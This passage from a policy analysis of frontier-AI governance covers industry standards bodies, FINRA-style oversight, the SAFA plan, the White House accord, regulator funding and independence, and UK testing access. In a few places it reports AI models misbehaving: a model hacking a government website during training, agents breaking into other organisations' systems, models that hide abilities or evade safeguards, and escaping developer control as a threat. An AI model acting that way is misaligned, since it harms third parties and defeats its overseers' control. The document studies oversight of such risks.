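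Like Anthropic, OpenAI looked to the federal government that month. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the day after a White House executive order on AI innovation and security. A Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives had also drafted a Great American AI Act. So the companies turned to the federal government first and only later planned a body without government oversight.

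### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests that the United States set up a private body under federal supervision. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The body would need a lot of money, mostly from industry, to hire good researchers and pay for computing power for large-scale testing.

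The body would first choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold. Any model scoring above the threshold would count as frontier, regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer released it openly. Start-ups and academics with less capable models would be exempt.

A frontier developer would then share each new model with the body before release. The body would test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests that involve national security. The body would replace outdated tests, perhaps every three months at first. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body should eventually write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

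All this would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved effective, the government could require models to pass them before deployment in the United States. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

The first stage is weaker than some readers thought. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that companies would submit models at least 30 days before release, but Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days", which is a maximum. A company could therefore comply by submitting its model two days before release, leaving very little time to study a system that carries out long chains of actions.

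People who often disagree liked the proposal. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and David Sacks, who generally opposes technology regulation, thought it better than direct government regulation. Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was already considering such a body. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would have supervised the new body, as it supervises FINRA.

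### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that writes rules for brokers, inspects its members, and fines, suspends or expels those that break the rules. A firm that trades securities for the American public must generally belong to FINRA, so expulsion usually puts the firm out of that business.

The SEC supervises FINRA's rulemaking and discipline. When FINRA wants to change a rule, it normally files a proposal with the SEC, which invites public comment and can reject it. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can amend its rules. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling one brokerage before the SEC could review the decision. By the same reasoning, a private body would probably need a public official to review any decision to block an AI model.

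William O. Douglas chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, when Congress created this system for brokers. He compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. The industry would do most of the policing, and the government would rarely need to step in because everybody knew it could. The nuclear industry's inspectorate, INPO, relied on the NRC in much the same way.

Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it is meant to protect, and whistleblowers say it does little about problem brokers at the biggest firms. The most telling criticism Kahn reports comes from Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who says that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay a few million dollars now and then than to follow the rules properly.

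In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as restricted, it did not label any. Using public records of complaints, penalties and links to expelled firms, the consultancy SLCG identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG may have an interest in finding bad brokers because it advises law firms on securities cases. FINRA may also have had innocent reasons for being slow to use a new power, but the gap is large.

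The criticisms show that supervision by a public agency does not guarantee that an industry body will be strict. They do not show that a government agency would have been tougher, because no comparable group of American brokers answers only to the SEC, and the SEC has also been accused of leniency.

FINRA also has an easier job than an AI body would. It mostly polices how brokers treat their customers, and a cheated customer can often get money back. It has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can lose the goodwill of one without losing much information or income. The SEC, which supervises FINRA, understands the securities business but not AI. If it supervised an AI body, it would have to trust that body's technical judgement or hire a second set of experts. The SEC's legal authority over self-regulatory organisations covers securities, so an AI body with compulsory powers would probably need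 a new act of Congress.

### Private bodies with a government licence

Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the knowledge to write good technical rules and cannot update them quickly enough. They propose a regulatory market in which the government sets only the goals. It might require that no more than one in 10,000 attempts to get help with a biological weapon succeed. Private regulators compete to find the best ways to meet the goals. Each developer must buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the government can withdraw a regulator's licence if its clients miss the goals.

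Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* makes the scheme optional. A developer that meets a licensed body's standards gets protection from lawsuits over what its customers do with the model. If a criminal used a certified model to attack a hospital, the hospital could sue the criminal but usually not the developer. Ball would withhold the protection from a developer that had been reckless or deceitful.

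California took up the idea in SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The original bill would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself against claims for personal injury or property damage. When certification is optional, this protection is a developer's main reason to pay for it.

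The people the model harms bear the burden of Ball's scheme. On 4 December 2026 King Charles launched a set of voluntary principles at Buckingham Palace, with Hassabis as their best-known backer from the technology industry. Under one of them, developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Criminal misuse of a capable model is a foreseeable harm, so Ball's scheme would be hard to reconcile with that principle. Ball could reply that a certified developer has already met its share of the responsibility by paying for safeguards, which is a fair answer if certification requires safeguards that work.

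Critics of licensed private bodies fear that certification would soon mean little, because companies would prefer the certifier with the weakest requirements. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the top ratings proved worthless.

The small number of frontier developers makes private certifiers more dependent on each client. Suppose six developers share three certifiers, so that each certifier has two clients. If each client pays $20m a year and the certifier's annual costs are $30m, it makes a profit of $10m. If it annoys one client and that client leaves, it loses $10m a year instead. In an industry of 600 developers, each certifier might have 200 clients, and losing one would reduce its income by half a percent.

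The government can respond by making leniency cost a private regulator more than losing a client would. Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled regulatory markets in 2023 and found that governments can easily choose the wrong incentive. If the government rewards regulators only for catching unsafe companies, the companies adjust to how hard the regulators look, and the regulators gain little by looking harder. The researchers recommend paying regulators by default and stopping the payment when the government finds that a regulator missed something it should have caught.

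That requires the government to find the misses, which takes some technical staff of its own. When catastrophes are rare, it may not learn of a miss until too late. Withdrawing a licence would also be hard in a market this small. If one of three certifiers lost its licence, two of the six developers would have no valid certificate, and they would lobby hard against the decision.

Letting developers choose their certifier also weakens the cooperation that develops through repeated dealings, much as rotating a regulator's staff does, because a developer that switches can leave its record behind. The government could fix this by requiring each certifier to pass the developer's files to the next one.

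### How the industry body lost its public supervisor

The federal plan stalled over the summer because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of reporting by the American outlet The Information, attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

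If this account is right, it is better evidence of industry influence than most of what researchers have collected, because identifiable executives opposed a specific plan and the plan stalled. It would still not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, because some officials may have disliked the order for their own reasons, and a strong case that the order served the public would also be necessary. Talking about what "the industry" wants can also be misleading, since in this account two companies helped to stop a supervised body that three others had wanted.

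OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were proceeding without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

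李 lists four planned tasks. SAFA would:

- support testing by outside organisations before a model's release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out what developers must do to keep the voluntary promises they have already made;
- accredit auditors.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought that CAISI, the government's testing centre, had too few resources for the testing that frontier models now require. But if SAFA did the testing, the companies would largely take over a public body's job, and CAISI's budget would be even harder to defend in Congress.

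The list of possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Paul Christiano was listed as a possible scientific adviser, and 李 describes him as both an adviser to CAISI and a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The companies had not yet approached everyone on the list, so it is weak evidence of who will run SAFA, but it shows how few people have the knowledge for such posts. One expert could have ties to the public tester, a developer and the industry body at the same time, even if nobody planned it.

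The companies have modelled SAFA on FINRA but left out the features that give FINRA its authority. Membership would be voluntary, no public agency would approve SAFA's rules, and by late September the companies had not said how it could penalise a member that broke them. A developer that defied SAFA might lose only a seal of approval, whereas a broker that defies FINRA loses its business. Without a public supervisor, SAFA would resemble Responsible Care, the chemical industry's ineffective programme, more than INPO.

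Rivalry might make SAFA somewhat stronger than that. If Google's model failed a test and Google released it anyway, OpenAI and Anthropic would have a strong incentive to tell customers. But they might be reluctant to do so, knowing that their own models would be tested too.

There was no reliable report of a launch by 4 December, so SAFA was probably still in preparation.

### The White House accord

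On 29 September President Trump signed a separate agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its formal title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. All of these commitments are voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

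The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI is 308 words long, according to Emirates 24/7's *AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to police itself*, and in October the administration had still not explained how it would work in practice. Robinson called it "no substitute for hard law". But in the libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers it a positive step in many ways, though one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

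The accord has gained some substance since. By mid-October the White House's AI task force had formally adopted its charter, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates, which CNA lists:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
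| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will put internal controls in place, including controls to stop models entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

Deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes the accord as nonbinding. A company could also meet the first deadline by hiring an undemanding auditor, since it chooses and pays the auditor.

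The accord covers one danger that Hassabis's tests could miss. Some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release. For instance, an OpenAI model was still in training when it hacked an Australian government website. A test in the last month before release comes too late for that, and a company might keep its most capable model for internal use and never submit it. An FAA for AI would have the same gap if it checked only finished models. The controls that the companies promised in December apply to what a model does inside the company. Although the accord is legally the weakest of these arrangements, it is aimed at a more immediate problem than some of the stronger ones, and a regulator with real powers would do well to copy its controls.

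### Do companies accept rules they helped to write?

The main argument for an industry body is that it would cause less hostility. Engineers who help draft a rule can remove expensive requirements that achieve little. Bardach and Kagan found that such requirements were a common source of resentment. Companies may also accept criticism from peers that they would contest in court if it came from an official. INPO bluntly told nuclear executives how badly their plants were run, and the executives mostly tolerated it.

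The warm reception of Hassabis's essay is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the proposal Altman and Musk praised would not have stopped either of them from releasing anything. Companies that helped to write a rule may support it much less once it delays a product worth billions of dollars. Brokers helped to build the system that FINRA now runs, yet according to Bennett some of the biggest still prefer paying fines to following the rules.

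An industry body can also shift hostility from the companies that write its rules to those that don't. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably be left out of SAFA's first round of assessments, but could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough. Meta would then face rules that three of its competitors had written. Some people in the industry already fear that SAFA will become a barrier to entry. Hassabis's plan to give open-source developers seats on the board would help, as would a threshold based on measured capabilities. But somebody still has to choose the benchmarks, and a small change in the threshold can decide which competitor has to submit its models.

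The slowdown that Hassabis mentions raises a similar problem. Rivals that agree to delay their products may break competition law, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission had already voiced suspicion of companies shielding themselves from competition. Approval by a public supervisor would make such an agreement easier to defend, so the companies lost that help when the federal plan stalled.

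Voters may be the hardest group to satisfy. After the November elections, Congress included many members who had campaigned against AI companies. If a model approved by SAFA caused serious harm, they could cite SAFA as proof that the industry had been judging its own safety, and write a harsher law than they would otherwise have wanted. The Atomic Energy Commission also had strict safety staff, but few people believed in those staff after losing trust in the agency. An industry body might therefore delay a fight with the state but make it worse.

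### Can members judge one another?

The case against industry bodies is that they are funded by the companies they oversee. FINRA has this problem too, but it would be worse in frontier AI. If three companies funded a body equally, each could threaten to take away a third of its budget by leaving. Compulsory membership would remove that threat, which is another reason a body that companies can quit is weaker than FINRA, however good its staff. Rules on funding and board seats can also help.

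Rivalry gives some protection, since OpenAI has no commercial reason to approve a dangerous model from Google. But each company will need the others' votes when its own model is under review. Scholz's game applies to them as much as to a regulator and a firm, and over time they might cooperate by going easy on one another.

Neither Amodei's agency nor a licensed body avoids the problem entirely. An agency's officials may hope to work for a developer, and a licensed body needs its clients' fees. The options differ in who can step in when the overseer is too soft. An agency answers to Congress and the courts, a licensed body can lose its licence, and the SEC oversees FINRA. Under the plans reported in September, SAFA would answer only to the companies.

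### Bengio's demand for a fixed path

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs the AI safety non-profit LawZero, accepts that there are pragmatic reasons to start with voluntary tests. But he wants "a clear and precise roadmap to transition from a voluntary to a mandatory model", and independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. Kahn reports this as a criticism of Hassabis, but Hassabis does foresee compulsory testing and disagrees with Bengio about what should trigger it.

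Hassabis would make the tests compulsory once they had proved effective and robust, but he does not specify who would decide this, or by when. The better the voluntary tests work, the sooner they become compulsory, so developers who oppose compulsory testing have an incentive to find fault with them. Because every test of AI has flaws, these developers could keep raising honest technical objections indefinitely.

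The history of voluntary promises supports Bengio. The companies that signed the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers. They intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. More than three years later, Congress had passed no such regulations, and the 2026 accord calls for another set of voluntary commitments from several of the same companies.

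Congress could reverse the incentive by setting a deadline for the threat of government action that Douglas likened to a shotgun. The law could provide, for example, that from January 2029 nobody may release a frontier model that has not passed the standards body's tests, and that a federal agency will write the tests if the body has no adequate ones by then. Companies that preferred their own tests to the agency's would then have a reason to develop good ones quickly.

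The tests may still be poor when the deadline arrives. Developers would then spend time and money passing tests that measure danger poorly, and the public might trust certificates that it should not. Congress could let a public official postpone the deadline once, for a fixed period and with published reasons. Letting the standards body decide would be a mistake, because its members would gain from every delay.

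## How should the body be funded, staffed and protected from political control?

Any overseer needs money, engineers and people to run it. Developers could supply plenty of money and engineers, while politicians usually control the budget and the top appointments. Protecting the body from one group can make it more dependent on the other. For example, a ban on company money gives the legislature more power to weaken the body by cutting its budget.

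### Taxes, levies and negotiated fees

The main sources of money differ in who could threaten to take it away.

| Source | Who could cut it | Failure it helps prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | The legislature, every year | Capture through funding | Small or unstable budgets |
| Compulsory levy | The legislature, by changing the law | Capture by any single payer | Legislators may set the wrong rate |
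| Fees negotiated with firms | The firms, at each renewal | Hostility over delays and charges | The body has to please those who pay |

Drug companies pay fees that cover much of the US Food and Drug Administration's cost of reviewing their products. Every five years, the agency negotiates the fees and its own performance targets with the companies before Congress renews the arrangement. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* associates these fees with faster approvals but also with more drugs later leaving the market for safety reasons. The speed targets could explain both, even if reviewers didn't favor the companies that pay. An AI overseer that agreed to similar targets would have to meet them several times a year for each developer.

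A compulsory levy gives firms less to bargain with. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes charging the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate. If spending on computing for AI is $400bn a year and the rate must fall between 0.05% and 0.1%, the overseer gets between $200m and $400m. A developer that buys a tenth of the computing pays $20m to $40m of that through higher prices, and it can't withhold the money without using less computing. The minimum rate also prevents hostile officials from cutting the levy to almost nothing.

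Some suppliers of computing power, including Google and Amazon, are also developers, so the levy would dilute developers' influence less than it first appears. The law would also have to count computers that a developer owns and uses itself.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a federal authority that would license AI companies and be funded by their charter fees, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). An authority that earned money from each charter it granted would have some reason to approve applications, unless applicants paid whether or not they succeeded.

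### Keeping industry money away from the standards

In July 2026 Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, proposed dividing the work so that company money could pay for some of it but not all. Nguyen and Tabassi had been the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and the chief AI adviser of CAISI's parent agency. Their plan separates three functions:

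- Safety specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only money from outside the industry would pay for them.
- Testing infrastructure is the shared equipment and software that evaluators use. Developers would pay for it, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds benchmarks.
- Evaluation applies the specifications to particular models. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would do this, such as RAND for national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology for civil rights.

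The aim is to avoid the conflict of interest that credit-rating agencies had before 2008. A developer that helps to buy a testing cluster gains little influence over the pass mark. Specifications are also probably the cheapest of the three, because writing them takes people rather than large amounts of computing power, so even a legislature unwilling to spend much could afford them.

The separation isn't complete, because tools affect what evaluators can measure. If the shared software recorded only an AI agent's final answer, no evaluator could check the steps that led to it, whatever the specifications required. Nguyen and colleagues also don't say who would pay the evaluators, although the credit-rating problem would be most likely to return through those payments. Neutral money may be scarce outside government. For example, Jaan Tallinn, a prominent funder of AI safety research, led an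 early investment round in Anthropic.

They would also have each developer sign a multiyear agreement that ties the funding it provides to access to its models, including models it uses only internally. A developer that disliked a finding could not quietly withdraw one while continuing to provide the other to appear cooperative.

### Pay, secondments and cooling-off periods

Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1m a year, so hiring ten would use up CAISI's regular budget of $10m. He doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn that much, which is one of his main reasons for preferring a private body under public supervision. Britain's AISI has persuaded many people to take a pay cut, so a public body can pay less than industry, though it still has to take industry salaries into account. Nguyen and colleagues suggest paying for students' education in return for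 government service, as American intelligence agencies do, but this would take several years to help.

Secondments are quicker. A company lends an engineer to the overseer for a year or so, and the engineer brings knowledge that the overseer could not otherwise get. But an engineer who expects to return to the company has a stronger reason than most officials to avoid annoying it. Thomas would therefore use seconded staff only on the committees that draft technical rules, and leave inspections to permanent employees. Mehta would let developers' staff rotate through the groups that respond to dangerous findings, if they stayed out of their own company's cases. Von Knebel warns that secondments can make the overseer more dependent on companies if the knowledge leaves with the person, so the overseer needs to write down what it learns.

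A ban on hiring former company staff would prevent some conflicts of interest but severely limit whom the overseer could hire. Suppose 200 people can reliably test whether a model is hiding its abilities, and 150 of them have worked for a frontier developer in the past five years. A ban would leave 50, and the overseer would have to compete with every developer to hire them. Such a rule can also deprive a body of its leader, as when the White House removed Collin Burns from CAISI over his time at Anthropic.

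It would usually be better to make new recruits sell their shares and stay out of their former employer's cases for a year or two. With six developers, a tester from Anthropic could still work on the other five. The head of the body can't as easily stay out of a sixth of its work, so a stricter rule for that role makes sense if it applies equally to former employees of every developer. Shares in a private company can also be difficult to sell because there are few buyers.

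Cooling-off periods, which restrict where staff can work after they leave, weaken the incentive to be lenient with a possible future employer, but they also discourage people from joining. A tester who earns $300,000 and could earn $1m at a developer would lose $1.4m if a two-year ban kept her at the lower salary for two more years. To make up for that over a four-year term, the overseer would have to pay her an extra $350,000 a year.

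A narrower ban could cover only the companies whose models an examiner had tested. If she had tested models from two of the six developers, she could still join any of the other four. But she would know less about how the developers compare, and comparison is one of an examiner's most useful tools.

Von Knebel also cites evidence that commissioners who later join the industry become more favourable to it in their last year in office. This suggests a cheaper rule requiring officials to declare job talks as soon as they begin and give up any case involving that employer. The rule would miss officials who hope for a job without discussing one, as the patent examiners may have done.

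### Boards that drift towards the industry

An industry-funded body can limit its members' influence by giving outsiders most of the seats on its board. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Thomas wants a similar public majority for AI, with staggered terms of more than four years. Developers would jointly elect the industry governors, so that no company had a seat of its own.

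This majority is thin. If one of FINRA's public governors sides with the industry, the vote is tied at 11 each, and if two do, the industry wins. Nguyen and colleagues also warn of "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest gradually change and pull the board away from public priorities. For example, a professor with no ties to developers might take a public seat, then keep it after she starts advising an investment fund that owns shares in a developer. Annual disclosures would deal with this if the rules also made her give up the work or the seat.

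Another of Thomas's safeguards could speed up the drift. Each new independent governor would need the support of most industry governors as well as most of the sitting independents. That should produce people whom companies respect, which reduces hostility. But on a board like FINRA's, six of the ten industry governors would have to accept every new independent, so the industry governors could keep rejecting the toughest candidates. Instead, they could be allowed to object publicly, with reasons, while the independents make the decision.

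Publishing records of who met the overseer, what each side asked for and what the overseer decided can make capture easier to notice. According to von Knebel, Peru's communications and energy regulators publish a table of the comments they receive on a proposed rule and explain why they accepted or rejected each one. This may also reduce resentment, because a developer whose objection failed could see that someone had considered it.

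Publishing technical discussions would make them less candid, because an engineer who expects to see her words online next week will say less about a weakness she isn't sure of. The overseer could keep those discussions confidential and promptly publish the requests and decisions. The same rule should cover politicians, since a record of developers' visits would reveal little if the important request came from a White House official by phone.

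### The ruling on the president's power to dismiss

The usual American way to protect a regulator from politics was to make it an independent commission, whose members the president appointed but could dismiss only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court ended that protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three and overruled a 1935 precedent.

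The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so anyone who exercises it must answer to him. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists the powers that counted against the FTC: issuing binding rules, deciding cases itself and suing in federal court. An AI regulator with real authority would need at least one of these powers.

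The Federal Reserve kept its protection. The Court left open whether lower-ranking officials can be protected, and it did not extend its rule to bodies with no executive power. The leaders of a body that only tested models and published the results might therefore still be protected from dismissal, though no court has settled this. If Congress also gave that body power to act on its findings, its leaders could lose that protection. Congress could instead protect the testers and put enforcement in a separate agency whose head the president can dismiss.

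Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw regulation in the Obama White House, sketched a full regulator under these conditions. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, proposes five members, one of them the chair, because a group deliberates more and brings in more points of view. The commission would:

- report on the main dangers within 90 days of its creation;
- investigate companies and require regular disclosures from them;
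- make rules, generally after weighing costs and benefits;
- impose civil penalties, which companies could challenge in court;
- issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, probably subject to review by judges.

He leaves open whether the body should license developers or accept funding from them, and calls the whole sketch tentative. He sees a good case for independence in principle, but thinks Congress probably can't grant it. The president might instead promise publicly to dismiss members only for good cause. No court would enforce that promise, and the next president would not be committed to it. But it would still make a dismissal more embarrassing, particularly if the Senate refused to confirm a replacement.

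### What Congress can still do

Congress can require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority of votes, before a commission acts. If a five-member commission needs four votes, the three members from the president's party must persuade at least one other member. The president could dismiss the other two, but the commission would then have too few votes to act.

This restrains a president who wants to use the regulator, but not one who wants it to do nothing. Who gains from paralysis depends on whether the law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. If it does, a paralysed commission blocks every new model, but if developers can release models unless the commission objects, it blocks none of them.

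Above the Law's *How to Slaughter Slaughter* (2026) suggests ending an agency's funding automatically if the president dismisses more than six people. The article presents the idea as half-formed. The rule would also give a president who disliked the agency an easy way to close it.

Private boards offer another way around the ruling. The president can't dismiss a private body's governors, and Thomas considers that the body's best protection against swings between parties. But a government supervisor must approve the body's rules, and the president can dismiss the supervisor. Thomas would limit the president's influence by confining the supervisor to certain subjects and requiring the supervisor to publish reasons that a court can review.

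The arrangement may also be illegal. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional, and the Cato Institute notes that the private body regulating American horse racing has faced similar objections in court. An AI body built this way could spend its first years defending its legality.

Congress could give judges the final decision on whether to halt a model, because they keep their jobs when the presidency changes hands. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which only the Commerce Department could seek a halt, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1bn in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have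 to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

This would make it harder to block a model over a political quarrel, a protection Anthropic has reason to want. It would also make it harder to stop a dangerous model on incomplete evidence. A halt of a few days, which would lapse unless a judge extended it, might reduce that drawback.

Private lawsuits protect against the opposite problem, a regulator that politicians have told to do nothing. *Congress Must Stand Up to the Supreme Court’s Attacks on Independent Agencies* (2025) gives the example of the federal agency that handles job discrimination. After Trump removed two of its Democratic commissioners, it dropped all its cases on behalf of transgender workers, but those workers could still sue their employers themselves. A similar right for people harmed by AI would preserve some enforcement,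 but it would also lead to more of the litigation that makes companies guarded.

### Does distance from politics help?

Supporters of independence expect it to reduce hostility because the rules would not change with each election. Financial regulation has had this problem. Mehta notes that in 2023 American officials tightened the process for deciding which financial firms needed special supervision, then proposed in 2026 to reverse part of the change. A developer that expects such reversals may do better to spend money on the next election than on building a good record with the current regulator.

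Chief Justice Roberts argued in *Slaughter* that voters know whom to blame when officials answer to the president and the president answers to voters. The ruling's official summary adds that agencies free of the president's control often become more subservient to Congress. Justice Gorsuch voted with the majority but wrote that so much power in a president's hands "invites real risks", according to Just Security's *Justice Gorsuch’s Slaughter Opinion is a Direct Threat to Congress*.

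Commissions were never fully independent, because, as the Center for Progressive Reform points out, presidents already chose most of their members, who tended to share the president's views. Distance from politicians also does not protect a regulator from the influence of firms. The New York Fed was further from electoral politics than most American regulators, yet its examiners worried about offending Goldman Sachs. Independence therefore seems to be a better remedy for political swings and personal grudges than for capture.

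It would be reasonable for elected politicians to decide openly how much danger the public should accept, and for the regulator's officials to decide whether a particular model exceeds that limit. A president who wanted a looser limit could then change it for every developer and answer for the result, but could not quietly spare one company or punish another. The two decisions would sometimes be hard to separate, since officials can hide a political choice inside a technical judgement.

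Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump can still veto bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a new law will need either his signature or a good number of Republican votes. Neither party knows who will appoint the regulator's leaders after the 2028 election, so both have some reason to limit what those leaders can do to political opponents.

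### Rules that expire

Bardach and Kagan describe a "regulatory ratchet" in which safety rules accumulate because nobody wants to take the blame for repealing one. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. Companies that opposed the rule then know when they can argue against it again, which gives them less reason to attack the regulator itself.

In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier favours sunset clauses but warns that temporary laws can become permanent after a careless review, and that an unclear expiry date leaves companies unsure whether compliance is worth the expense.

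An expiry date for the whole regulator would be riskier than one for a single rule. The developer described earlier values next year's money at 80% of this year's and meets the regulator four times a year. If it thinks the regulator has only a 50% chance of renewal, its *w* just before the deadline is about 0.47, far below the 2/3 needed to make complying the better choice. To reach that threshold, the chance of renewal would have to be about 70%. The developer would also have a strong reason to lobby for the regulator to lapse. It would be safer to make the regulator permanent and let its detailed technical rules expire.

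Scheduled reviews are milder, because a rule survives unless someone changes it. They can achieve very little. Frazier reports that nine federal agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed few of them. But in a later study of 22 agencies, reviews led agencies to revise, clarify or delete text 90% of the time, though a clarification may be trivial. Frazier cites the economist Joseph Aldy's advice that officials issuing a major rule should set out how they will later judge it. For AI, Mehta suggests reviewing reporting requirements at least once a year, with a faster process for new dangers.

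Frazier also recommends sunrise clauses, which delay a law until the regulator can enforce it. California's privacy agency missed its deadlines for writing rules, and a court postponed enforcement. An AI law might take effect only once the regulator had hired 50 testers, so that the first demands developers received were clear and came from people who could understand the answers. But a legislature that opposed the law could then block it by refusing to fund the hiring, unless the law also set a final start date that applied regardless of staffing.

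Expiry dates can also apply to extra scrutiny of individual companies. If a developer hides an incident, the regulator might inspect that developer twice as often for two years, then return to the normal schedule if it finds nothing else. Officials would have to give new reasons to extend the extra inspections, which would otherwise end on the set date even if the people who had argued over the incident still disliked each other.

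## How can evaluators and auditors get access to AI companies and stay independent?

An overseer with secure funding and good engineers can do little without access to the models. Most outside examiners of frontier AI have access because a developer agreed to give it, and a developer that can withdraw it has some power over what they report.

### Britain loses its early access and gets it back

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without a test by Britain's AISI, which has no power to require one. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit the model to AISI but gave similar American organisations access. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. Anthropic did not answer IT Pro's questions, and Bloomberg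 reported that the company gave AISI no explanation.

The British government's public response was mild, and a government that hopes to regain access can't easily be harsher. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI, as well as Anthropic, to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities judged the models secure. By 25 September, Anthropic had declined twice in a month to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026).

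On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again be able to test leading models before release. The Telegraph had reported the day before that the White House had reversed its request, though neither Trump's spokespeople nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Bloomberg via NDTV Profit).

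LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* blames the White House request for the missing Mythos 5.1 test as well. This is doubtful because Anthropic released the model about three weeks before news of the request appeared, though the White House could have made the request privately before then. AISI had also published an unflattering account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by the previous Mythos model. There is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating, and the company had itself disclosed that its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. But AISI's staff can't rule it out, and they may remember the episode when they draft their next report.

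### An honest reason to soften a finding

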